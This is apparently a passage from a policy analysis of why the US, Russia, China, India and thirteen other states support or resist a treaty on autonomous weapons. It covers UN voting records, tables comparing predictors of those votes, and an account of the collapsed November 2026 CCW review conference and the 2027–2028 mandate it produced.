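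The resolution did very little by comparison. Its main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva, which the UN secretariat expected to cost about $78,000. But the United States objected to where such talks might lead, and its concern had some basis. The Dutch delegate had told the committee that the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint". Mexico, which voted for the resolution, also noticed a possible trend towards setting standards of behaviour.

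The US delegate welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN, but US reluctance extends beyond the UN. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries stayed out of a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI.

At home, the Pentagon sets its own rules on autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive is the source of the American wording on human judgment. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some systems are exempt, including crew-supervised defences such as the Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Under a 2023 law, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive,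 but it does not need Congress's consent.

In November 2025 the US delegate cited the American military's directive on autonomous weapons as evidence of good conduct, noting that it had been the first military in the world to adopt one. The directive imposes real procedures, but it differs from a treaty because the US government can rewrite it and other governments have no right to complain if it does.

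American programmes suggest why the Pentagon wants to keep that freedom. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Deliveries fell well short of the target, but the budget request for fiscal 2026 nevertheless listed autonomy separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion. That figure includes many drones that people steer or supervise, so it overstates spending on weapons that choose their own targets. The Air Force is also testing uncrewed jets to fly beside its fighters, and says people will decide when they use weapons.

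None of these programmes would obviously be unlawful under the narrower two-tier proposals. The Pentagon would mainly lose future options, such as swarms that pick out enemy soldiers after losing contact with their operators. Competition with China makes such options seem more valuable. Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, connects the American votes of 2025 to President Trump's call to win a "race" for global dominance in AI, and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would threaten their work.

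### Russia

Russia has opposed a treaty more consistently than any other major power. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that Russia rejected both a binding instrument and a moratorium on developing or using autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations record, the delegate thought that the expert group already "strikes a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and the legitimate defence interests" of states. Russia also denied that the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience were enough alone to justify banning a weapon. Those phrases come from the Martens clause, which campaigners often rely on. The clause is a provision of humanitarian law dating from 1899 that protects people in cases no treaty covers.

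The word "balance" is useful to Russia partly because the CCW works by consensus, so Russia can reject any balance it dislikes there. In 2023 it told the committee that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. In 2025 it suggested that the UN Disarmament Commission, which also works by consensus, could discuss military AI at no extra cost.

The United States and Russia both voted against the military AI resolution, but for nearly opposite reasons. The United States feared that it would lead to global control of American technology, while Russia feared that the West would write the standards. According to the UN Transcripts record, Russia's delegate said the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of "responsible use", with criteria unknown to humanitarian law. The two votes suggest that neither government wanted rules it could not control.

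Accounts of the November 2026 conference differ on how far Russia was responsible for its failure. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russian objections. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also attributes the failure to Russia, whereas Jurist names both Russia and the United States. The accounts are compatible because one objector can block agreement under consensus. Russia's persistence may have spared the United States from blocking a treaty mandate by itself.

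Jurist also reports that Russia raised procedural objections. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference, according to 日本時事新聞, though the final document does not name the states responsible.

Russia's war in Ukraine gives it an immediate interest in autonomous weapons. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and jamming is much less effective against a drone that can finish an attack alone. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that an operator steers by video, reportedly locks onto its target automatically in the last part of its flight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself using a commercial American processor. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to its enemy's weapons. Its own forces also use automatic guidance, and it is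 unclear how often either side lets a drone choose its target.

Russia also gets around jamming without autonomy, by flying large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the operator's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. These drones have a limited range, however, and a treaty banning autonomous drones would deprive Russia of something it could use immediately. That alone makes its resistance during the war easy to predict.

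### China

China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but says it wants a treaty eventually. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement supporting negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", which leaves China to judge when that is. In the same statement, China urged all countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons and to use military AI in line with humanitarian law.

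Some of China's appeals for restraint seem aimed at the United States. In 2021, the South China Morning Post reported, China's disarmament ambassador Li Song addressed them to "especially great powers" and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority".

On practical matters, China's position is closer to Russia's. In a working paper for the CCW's parties, China (2025) supported balancing legitimate military security needs against humanitarian concerns and called for decisions by consensus. It also asked the expert group to make substantive progress soon and presented the CCW as a place to carry out President Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative. Russia showed less enthusiasm for international governance, and the United States rejected it.

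At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, China's delegate hoped that the November conference would reach "a mutually acceptable mandate", according to the UN's automatic transcript. Any state can declare a mandate unacceptable, so the statement did not commit China to a treaty. In November, China joined the consensus for two more years of work. Bot Mutiny lists China with European and NATO states and Iran, separately from the seven countries that led the push for a protocol. Press accounts name Russia, or Russia and the United States, as the main obstacle. China seems to have taken a middle position, as it had in New York three weeks earlier.

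China's armed forces are less cautious than its diplomats. The government predicted in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese military writers have since treated AI as central to modernising the military. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, though a parade cannot show whether any of them chooses its own targets. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes, but he represented a rival government and relied on the manufacturers' marketing.

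China's position has two plausible explanations. It may be waiting for the United States, as it has with the treaty banning nuclear tests, which both countries signed in 1996 and neither has ratified. Or it may want credit for supporting a ban that would never apply to it. China's five-part definition, which excludes nearly every known weapon, supports the second explanation, because a government that wanted to limit American drones would have little reason to propose a ban that did not cover them.

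But both explanations could be true at different times. A narrow definition protects China while the United States stays outside any treaty, and China could widen it if the Americans agreed to negotiate. A better test of China's intentions would be a proposal to restrict both countries' existing weapons, and its papers to the expert group contain no such proposal.

### India

India was the only one of the four to move towards the majority. It voted no in 2023 and yes in 2025, but it did not vote for the paragraph about future negotiations.

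India's remarks on older weapons are the clearest guide to its reasoning. On the day of the 2023 vote, according to the United Nations record, its delegate explained an abstention on the landmine treaty by citing the "legitimate defensive role" of anti-personnel mines. India preferred the CCW's protocol on mines, which restricts them without banning them, because the protocol takes account of the defence needs of states, "especially those with long borders". India hopes to eliminate mines once other technologies can do the same job at a reasonable cost. It also abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty, which it keeps under review in light of its defence and foreign policy interests.

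India has long borders with Pakistan and China and has fought both recently. A clash with Chinese troops in the Himalayas in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers, and in May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days. During that conflict India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, reportedly with the Israeli Harop, whose operator can watch through a camera and call off the attack. India has also bought the Harpy, a related weapon.

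India's rivalries with Pakistan and China make a treaty awkward. If India and Pakistan both accepted the limits on targets and areas that Pakistan wants, India would lose part of its advantage over its smaller neighbour. If China stayed out, India would also have accepted limits that its stronger neighbour had not. That risk gives India a reason to care whether others join and comply, like the exposed middle state in the previous section. India's spending on military AI is also modest. The government has earmarked about a billion rupees a year, roughly $12 million, for its Defence AI Project Agency, although other budgets pay for drones and missiles.

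Pakistan's warning about accidental launches applies to India too, since a faulty Pakistani system could fire a missile at India. A rule that kept people in charge of responses would protect both countries, even if China never joined.

India may have changed its vote more because of the forum than because of the weapons. Russia had complained that the 2023 resolution would move the subject to the UN, but the 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish their work. India belongs to the CCW and can block a decision there. Its abstention on the paragraph about negotiations fits this explanation, since India gave up little by supporting more work by the expert group.

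India also objects to applying human rights law in war. After India voted for the military AI resolution in 2025, its delegate said that human rights law creates no obligations for India in wartime and that the First Committee was the wrong place to discuss the subject, according to UN Transcripts. This objection probably also explains why India abstained on the sentence about international law in the autonomous weapons resolution. The United States objected to the military AI text on similar grounds. A treaty confined to humanitarian law, like the expert group's final report, would avoid this objection but would cover police and border forces less fully.

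### Which reasons predict behaviour

All four governments stand to gain a military advantage from autonomous weapons, and this is the best predictor of which rules they will accept. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the states with the technology, including the United States and Russia, as "reluctant to have their hands tied". The American draft articles would have banned only weapons that were already unlawful, and China's proposed ban would have covered almost nothing.

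The four have followed the same pattern with other weapons. All of them joined the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers, weapons none of them depended on, but none joined the landmine treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions. They will accept binding rules that restrict little they need, so they do not seem to object to treaties on principle. Their attitude to autonomous weapons looks more like a judgement about how useful the weapons are.

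Supporters of a treaty reply that the major powers' advantage will not last. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast, so the states that resist rules today may later face the same weapons themselves. Mexico also raised fairness in 2025, telling the committee that there was a clear asymmetry between countries that already use military AI and those that do not. A government that expects to stay ahead can accept the spread of cheap weapons, though the argument about spread should appeal to cautious defence planners. Russia needs its drones this year, regardless of what weapons other countries may have in ten years.

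**Fear that rivals will cheat** is more evident in explanations of the major powers' resistance than in their behaviour. In 2023 Breaking Defense summarised the American worry as being that a treaty would hamper life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it. The analysis in Geopolitechs attributes a similar fear to both the United States and China. Military AI is closely guarded, so compliance is hard to check, and each side worries that the other will break its commitments or benefit from everyone else's restraint.

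The fear that rivals would cheat probably matters to India, which has two armed neighbours, but for the United States and Russia it seems to be a further reason for a position they would hold anyway. A government that mainly feared cheating would normally ask for stronger guarantees. The United States instead proposed a non-binding text, which gives even less protection than a binding one against a rival that ignores it. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of human control, which would make cheating hard to define. Both governments also accept humanitarian law as binding although their enemies may violate it.

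Supporters of a treaty can also point out that a rule may influence states that never join. India, which has not joined the landmine treaty, told the committee in 2023 that it was observing a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines. The treaty may not have caused that decision, since India has other reasons to control mine exports, but the moratorium shows that a state may follow part of a rule without accepting all of it.

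American and Russian statements throughout the period claim that **autonomy can spare civilians**. The 2020 US statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* treated the use of new technology for humanitarian benefit as one of the main challenges before that group. The United States argued again in its November 2026 paper that suitable use of autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators, citing presentations on defence, counter-terrorism and mines given to the expert group.

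The claim that autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths is true in some settings. A missile that recognises a tank, and breaks off if it finds none, will probably kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage against the same position. But much of that benefit comes from better sensors and guidance, which would also help a weapon whose operator approves each target. A fair test would compare two equally accurate weapons, one with a person approving the strike and one without. Autonomy itself would then help mainly where the person was too slow or the radio link had failed. Such cases exist, and the Phalanx is one, but they support only a narrower claim.

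Removing the person can also add danger, according to the ICRC, because users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where. This makes it hard for a commander to judge how many civilians will be nearby. Even a weapon that identifies a military truck perfectly might hit it beside a school.

Accuracy protects civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Kherson province, in southern Ukraine, and that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. This weakens Russia's humanitarian argument, but it is also a problem for supporters of a treaty, because human control did not prevent the killings even though the operators could see their victims on video. Human control is valuable in such cases partly because it leaves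 a person whom a court can hold responsible.

The claim that AI weapons can save civilians adds little to the case against new rules. A two-tier treaty would still allow many accurate weapons, and a government confident in its technology should have little trouble accepting a duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. The expert group dropped the clause containing that duty in September 2026, in the same final days when Human Rights Watch reported that Russia and the United States were insisting on changes. It is unclear whether either country asked for this cut. They may also have worried about how a court would interpret the clause, but that concern has little to do with saving civilians.

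**Dislike of outside limits on a general technology** explains the timing of the American change, which military advantage cannot. In 2024 the United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on both autonomous weapons and military AI. In 2025 it voted against both, although it had the same autonomous weapons programmes and the same rivalry with China. The change followed the arrival of an administration hostile to UN oversight of AI.

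This reason applies less to Russia, China and India. Russia objects to Western standards more than to standards in general. China and India both voted for the military AI resolution. China wants an international system for governing the technology, which would give it a say over American conduct as well as its own. India's objections concern human rights law and treaty negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty answer that their proposals would regulate weapons, not other uses of AI. The expert group defines these weapons by what they can do, so its definition covers a Phalanx even if it uses no AI, and excludes a language model that writes supply reports. A protocol based on that definition would threaten American technology companies much less than open-ended talks on every military use of AI. Yet the United States has opposed both, and it also opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2023,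 under a president who was not generally hostile to the UN. A future administration could therefore return to voting yes at the UN in New York without moving closer to accepting a treaty.

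## States that break the pattern

Knowing a state's size helps little in predicting its vote on autonomous weapons, mainly because nearly all states are small or middle-sized and nearly all of them vote yes. Predicting that only the four major powers would withhold support gives the right answer for 158 of the 169 states that took part in the First Committee's 2025 vote. It is wrong about India, which voted yes, and ten smaller states that did not. Predicting that every state would vote yes gives the right answer for 156. On the paragraph about future negotiations, the two predictions are right for 139 and 135 of the 153 states that voted.

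This section examines thirteen states whose positions don't match what their size would predict, or match it only by coincidence. These states are more useful than the ones that fit the pattern for finding out what else shapes a state's position.

### Israel and Pakistan

Israel has about ten million people, yet a 2026 report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot*, listed it with the United States, Russia and India as one of four powerful states blocking binding rules. In the 2025 committee vote, Israel opposed the paragraph on future negotiations. According to the UN General Assembly roll call, only Israel, Russia and the United States voted against mentioning the Secretary-General's call for a treaty. But Israel only abstained on keeping the subject on the agenda, so it seems to object less to the discussion than to its possible outcome.

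Israel would lose weapons under a strict treaty, and sales too if the treaty restricted transfers. It has fought on several fronts since October 2023, and it exported about $14.8 billion of arms in 2024. Its customers for the Harpy have included Türkiye, South Korea, India and China. Opposition from Israel and other arms producers weakened the result of the November 2026 review conference. One diplomat who attended told Reuters that "the military powers managed to impose many obstacles" to a protocol, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

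Pakistan has nuclear weapons, a strong army and a hostile neighbour, but in 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it voted for the resolution and for its passages on the Secretary-General's call and on future negotiations.

Pakistan is not generally keen on weapons treaties. It has not joined the landmine and cluster munitions conventions, and for years it has blocked talks in Geneva's Conference on Disarmament on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear bombs. It argues that such a treaty would lock in India's larger stockpile. When the First Committee took up the subject in 2025, Pakistan, Israel and Iran were the states that asked for a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will.

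Pakistan seems to favour binding rules when they would constrain India more than Pakistan. India spends roughly eight times as much on defence and could better afford a race in autonomous weapons. This suggests that Pakistan's size relative to India matters, rather than its rank in the world. Pakistan's support may be only a gesture, since India can block any treaty in the CCW and Pakistan risks little by asking for one. But Pakistan has also tabled detailed proposals and was among the five countries that spoke most in Geneva in March 2026, which suggests a more serious interest.

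### Poland and Türkiye

Poland and Türkiye were the only NATO members to abstain on the 2025 resolution as a whole, but they voted quite differently on its separate paragraphs.

Poland voted for the paragraph on future negotiations. It abstained on the Secretary-General's call for a treaty, on the 2025 consultations in New York and on putting the item on the next year's agenda. The paragraph it supported concerns work within the CCW, while two of the three it did not support concern the Assembly's own role. Poland therefore seems to want negotiations kept in Geneva, where every party must agree, rather than to oppose them. Its choice also fits a working paper that the European Union (2025) and eight other European states submitted to the CCW's parties that November, urging all countries outside the convention to join it.

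The threat from Russia gives Poland a reason to want that protection. Russian drones entered its airspace in September 2025, two months before the committee vote, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Al-Monitor (2026) described the withdrawals of Poland and other European states from the landmine treaty as part of the tense setting for the March 2026 talks. But Latvia and Lithuania, which face the same threat and left the same treaty, did the reverse, voting for the resolution and abstaining on future negotiations. Fear of Russia evidently did not determine how these governments voted. Poland explained its vote on landmines to the committee but not its vote on autonomous weapons.

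Türkiye abstained on every vote on the autonomous weapons text. It voted for the military AI resolution and for all seven operative paragraphs put to a separate vote, so it did not object to the UN discussing the wider subject. Nor does it oppose weapons bans in principle, as it has belonged to the landmine treaty since 2004.

Türkiye's arms industry is a more likely reason for its abstention. The Turkish company Baykar has sold armed drones to more than thirty countries, and STM makes the Kargu-2. In September 2026 Türkiye worked to keep the expert group's report from creating any duty beyond existing law, as its statements on the word "must" and on human control showed. Abstaining let Türkiye protect its arms industry without joining Russia, Israel and the United States in voting against.

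### South Korea and Ukraine

South Korea co-sponsors the UN's resolution on military AI and hosted an international summit on the subject in Seoul in 2024, but it is more hesitant about a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons as a whole but, like Japan, abstained on two paragraphs, one on the Secretary-General's call for a treaty and the other on future negotiations. South Korea and Japan are American allies, and the United States voted against both paragraphs.

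South Korea has a clear military reason to want AI weapons. North Korea keeps well over a million people under arms, while South Korea's forces have shrunk to about 450,000 because of its low birth rate. Machines could replace some of the missing soldiers. As early as the 2000s, Samsung Techwin built a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, for the border with the North. It could reportedly fire without an operator's approval, although the authorities said a person would always decide.

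South Korea was nonetheless one of three countries that spoke ten times or more at the expert group's last session. If it wanted no rules, it could have left the objections to Russia. It more likely wants rules it can accept, and would rather help write them as voluntary norms first.

Ukraine's position is less clear. In 2025 it took part in none of the twelve committee votes on the autonomous weapons text, which covered individual paragraphs and the text as a whole. At the same session it voted for the military AI resolution and on each of the seven operative paragraphs put to a separate vote, so its delegation was not simply absent. In the Assembly that December it neither opposed the autonomous weapons text nor abstained, so it either voted yes or again did not vote.

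Ukraine is usually willing to take an isolated position. On the same day in December, according to the United Nations record, it was the only state to abstain on preventing an arms race in outer space, a text that Russia co-sponsored, and only Ukraine, Israel and the United States opposed another resolution on space. Ukraine therefore probably meant to vote neither yes nor no in the committee on autonomous weapons. Voting yes would have been awkward given its growing use of drones that can finish an attack by themselves, and voting no would have put it alongside Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

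Ukraine still engages with the CCW, however. It was one of eight states that joined the European Union in its November 2025 working paper, which restated a commitment to comply fully with humanitarian law. That commitment covers only existing law, so Ukraine remains free to decide about new law after the war.

### Britain, France and Germany

All three voted for the 2025 resolution and for its paragraph on future negotiations. They also voted for the line noting the Secretary-General's call for a treaty, on which South Korea and Poland abstained. Their votes make them look like supporters, although they have some of Europe's largest arms industries.

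Voting for the resolution committed these states to little. Stop Killer Robots called it "a modest approach" that did not prejudge what the expert group would produce. Britain delivered a joint explanation of vote for a group of states, so at least some yes voters wanted to record their own reading of the text.

Britain has generally worked with the United States in Geneva and supported its proposals of 2022 and 2023. France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017 and later moved towards a two-tier approach, but for both the first tier, the weapons to be banned, is narrow. France rules out fully autonomous weapons but keeps open the option of partly autonomous ones. Germany's governing parties promised in their coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021 to work for an international ban, but only on weapons entirely beyond human control.

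These governments can therefore favour a prohibition and still keep their existing weapons. Britain's Brimstone missile can search a set area by radar for armoured vehicles and attack those it recognises. Like the Harpy, it would probably count as an autonomous weapon under the expert group's definition and probably stay lawful under a narrow first tier. Such a treaty would at most require Britain to limit where and for how long the missile may search, which its forces would have to consider anyway.

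None of the three has said that the result must be binding. France reminded delegates in September 2026 that the group's text was not a treaty. Their votes are good evidence that they want the talks to continue, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if the United States stayed outside.

### Burundi, Belarus, Nicaragua and Argentina

These four states have few advanced weapons to protect, so their votes are hard to explain by military advantage. None of them explained its vote on autonomous weapons in the committee, so the roll calls are the best evidence of what they wanted.

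Belarus, which depends on Russia for its defence, is the simplest case. Like Russia, it voted against both future negotiations and the resolution. But it abstained on the Secretary-General's call for a treaty and on the military AI resolution, both of which Russia opposed.

Nicaragua barely breaks the pattern. It voted for future negotiations, for the mention of the Secretary-General's call and for keeping the item on the agenda, but abstained on the paragraph about the New York consultations and on the whole text. Nicaragua often sides with Russia and China at the UN. That December, only Nicaragua, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea voted against a Japanese-led resolution on nuclear disarmament. Its abstention on the whole text may have been a courtesy to Russia. Nicaragua had supported a treaty at Belén two years earlier, and the abstention does not show that it now opposes one.

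Argentina now opposes negotiations. It was one of five states to vote against the paragraph on them, with Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States. Its size, arms industry and neighbours were much the same in 2025 as when it supported the Protocol VI draft, but its government had changed. President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, has aligned the country closely with the United States and Israel. In 2025 the three countries cast the only votes against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Argentina does not always vote with the other two, however, and supported the outer space resolution that they opposed.

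That leaves Burundi, whose motives remain unclear. It abstained on the autonomous weapons text in committee, voted no in the Assembly a month later, and abstained again in October 2026. The no vote was probably not a mistake, because in December 2025 Burundi voted against all three of the Assembly's resolutions on AI and weapons. It was not obviously following a patron either, since in the same committee session it voted for two nuclear disarmament resolutions that both the United States and Russia opposed. Burundi has a tense relationship with Rwanda, and its soldiers have fought in eastern Congo against rebels whom Rwanda supports, but it has no evident stake in autonomous weapons.

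### Comparing four predictors

The table lists each state's votes in the 2025 committee and three features that might explain them. It omits size, the fourth predictor, because none of the thirteen is a major power. "Industry" means a sizeable industry that makes armed drones or similar weapons. The last column names the major power the state relies on most for protection, weapons or political support.

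| State | Resolution | Future negotiations | Industry | Hostile neighbour | Leans on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | No | No | Yes | Yes | United States |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | China |
| Poland | Abstained | Yes | Yes | Yes | United States |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | No | United States |
| South Korea | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Yes | United States |
| Ukraine | Did not vote | Did not vote | Yes | Yes | United States |
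| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | United States |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | United States |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | United States |
| Burundi | Abstained | Did not vote | No | Yes | None |
| Belarus | No | No | No | Yes | Russia |
| Nicaragua | Abstained | Yes | No | No | Russia |
| Argentina | Abstained | No | No | No | United States |

Each predictor gives a simple rule for how a state should vote. Size predicts that all thirteen states will vote yes. Each of the other three predicts that a state will withhold support if it has the feature and vote yes otherwise. The alignment rule is based on the 2025 vote, when the United States and Russia voted no and China abstained. Not voting counts here as withholding support, which is a guess about what Ukraine and Burundi meant.

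| Predictor | Right on the resolution | Right on future negotiations | Clearest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile neighbour | 8 of 13 | 9 of 13 | Pakistan, Türkiye, Argentina |
| Alignment with a major power | 7 of 13 | 6 of 13 | Pakistan, Britain, France, Germany |
| Size | 5 of 13 | 6 of 13 | Israel, Türkiye, Belarus |
| Industry | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 | Britain, France, Germany, Belarus |

Having a hostile neighbour is the best predictor, but only narrowly. Guessing that all thirteen states withheld support would be right 8 and 7 times. Several entries are also debatable. Belarus counts as having a hostile neighbour because it regards NATO as a threat, but its neighbours have not attacked it. If its entry were "No", the hostile-neighbour rule would be right only 7 and 8 times. Türkiye has long-standing disputes with Greece, and Ukraine relies on Europe as well as the United States. Changing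 any one entry moves a score by one point, which is enough to change some rankings.

This qualitative comparison covers thirteen states chosen because they break the pattern, so it cannot show how much each factor matters across the whole UN. In particular, it understates the importance of size, because the states were chosen for taking positions that their size would not predict.

Alignment, one of the two leading predictors, does poorly against the full roll call if it means a formal alliance. No other NATO member joined the United States in voting no. Russia leads the Collective Security Treaty Organization, whose other members are Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, but only Belarus voted with it. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, which has frozen its participation in the alliance, voted yes, and Tajikistan did not vote.

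Counting how often two states vote alike is no better as a measure of alignment. On seven other disarmament resolutions in the same session, Poland voted with Russia six times and with the United States three times, though Poland is not a Russian ally. Defining alignment as a government's political sympathies works better, as in Argentina, but those sympathies are harder to define in advance and easy to infer from the votes they are supposed to explain.

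A **hostile neighbour** is a better explanation. Eighteen states voted against or abstained on the paragraph on future negotiations. At least ten of them face a serious military threat close to home: India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. But Armenia, Estonia, Finland, Georgia, Moldova and Norway voted for the paragraph, and most of them have as much reason to worry about a neighbour as Latvia does. A nearby threat makes a government more likely to hesitate, as the exposed middle state does in the formula, but it doesn't determine how that government votes.

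The predictor does not explain why Pakistan and Israel differ on binding rules. Both have hostile neighbours, but Israel is ahead of its rivals in this technology, while Pakistan expects to fall behind India. A threatened state may be more likely to want rules if its rivals would lose more from them than it would. Latvia and Lithuania don't fit this explanation easily, since they are far weaker than Russia and still abstained. They may doubt that Russia would obey.

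Industry ranks last because states that sell weapons take both sides. Israel and Türkiye resist rules that might limit their weapons, while Britain, France and Germany support talks on rules that they expect to satisfy already. Industry would probably be a better predictor of a state's position if the proposed treaty were stricter. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants, would force the three European governments to choose between their industries' future products and their current votes.

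## Consensus, majority votes and voluntary declarations as routes to rules

The choice of forum largely determines what happens when states disagree about autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so disagreement blocks new rules, which suits governments satisfied with existing law. Where a majority can decide, supporters can adopt a treaty despite objections. A voluntary declaration avoids this conflict because it contains few obligations, and a government can withdraw from it at any time.

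### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with three rival mandates for the expert group to consider. Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed the earliest in October, and wanted the group to negotiate a protocol over three sessions in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes a newsletter on the laws of war at Lex International and plainly favours a treaty.

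On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, released a slower version with sessions in both 2027 and 2028. He did so as the future chair, so the text was more an attempt to find common ground than a Peruvian demand. The United States followed on 4 November with its five-year plan for a non-binding text. The table compares the three proposals with the eventual decision, using figures from 日本時事新聞.

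| Mandate | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of open legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Treaty supporters could also point to a new vote in New York. On 29 October the First Committee had called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). This went further than the 2025 resolution, which mentioned "future negotiations". But the word "instrument" let governments vote yes without asking for a protocol, and it later let the Geneva talks avoid committing to one.

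A dispute over procedure nearly stopped the conference before it reached any of this. The week before, Russia had held up two smaller CCW meetings, one on mines and one on explosive remnants of war, by refusing to accept their agendas unless the parties restricted observers. Observers are states and organisations outside the convention that may attend and speak but take no part in decisions. Russia wanted them to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", with the slot ending if any party complained.

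Russia's complaint was about the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, reports that Ireland, then holding the EU Council presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and that the United States also objected to them. Washington and Moscow were therefore on opposite sides of this argument in the week they were both resisting a protocol.

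Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference on its opening day. The parties never adopted an agenda. They continued to meet in private and could still take a decision at the end, but they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, and they dropped the opening part of their final declaration.

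By the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, and a government that is open to negotiating may still dislike the resulting text. Even so, if all 98 belong to the CCW, they would make up about three-quarters of its 128 parties, enough to pass the proposal under almost any voting rule.

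The parties were not voting, however. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts of Schialer's mandate. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

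On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols. During the night, treaty supporters made one concession after another. The proposal became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.

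At about 2 a.m. the draft still called for the group to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the verb "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both were gone. Delegates said quietly that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, but it was also a convenient position at that hour, because nobody in the room could argue with Moscow directly.

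The United States had helped to weaken the text before then, in Løvold's account, but the last objections he describes were Russian.

Press accounts disagree about where the other states stood. Governments' own statements and votes show that Europe was divided between those that wanted a protocol and those that wanted the talks to continue, and no European party to the CCW is on record as having blocked the mandate. Three EU members, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, were among the seven countries that led the push for a protocol, and Belgium is also in NATO. In October Norway, another NATO member, had asked the First Committee for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Other European states were less committed, and Britain, France and Germany had not said that the result must be binding. This record does not support Bot Mutiny's account, which grouped China with Iran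 and the European and NATO states, apart from the seven.

China belongs with neither group. It abstained on the October resolution, and its diplomats had asked only for a mandate everyone could accept. None of the accounts of the final night describes China defending a protocol or objecting to one, and it did not need to object because Russia was already doing so.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

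The expert group now has two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its 2023 mandate gave it three years and asked it only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".

Russia won the dispute over the verb, but the choice may matter less than the hours spent on it suggest. In 2019 a General Assembly resolution sponsored by Russia set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024. That mandate named a convention, however, while the new one refers to an instrument without prejudging its nature.

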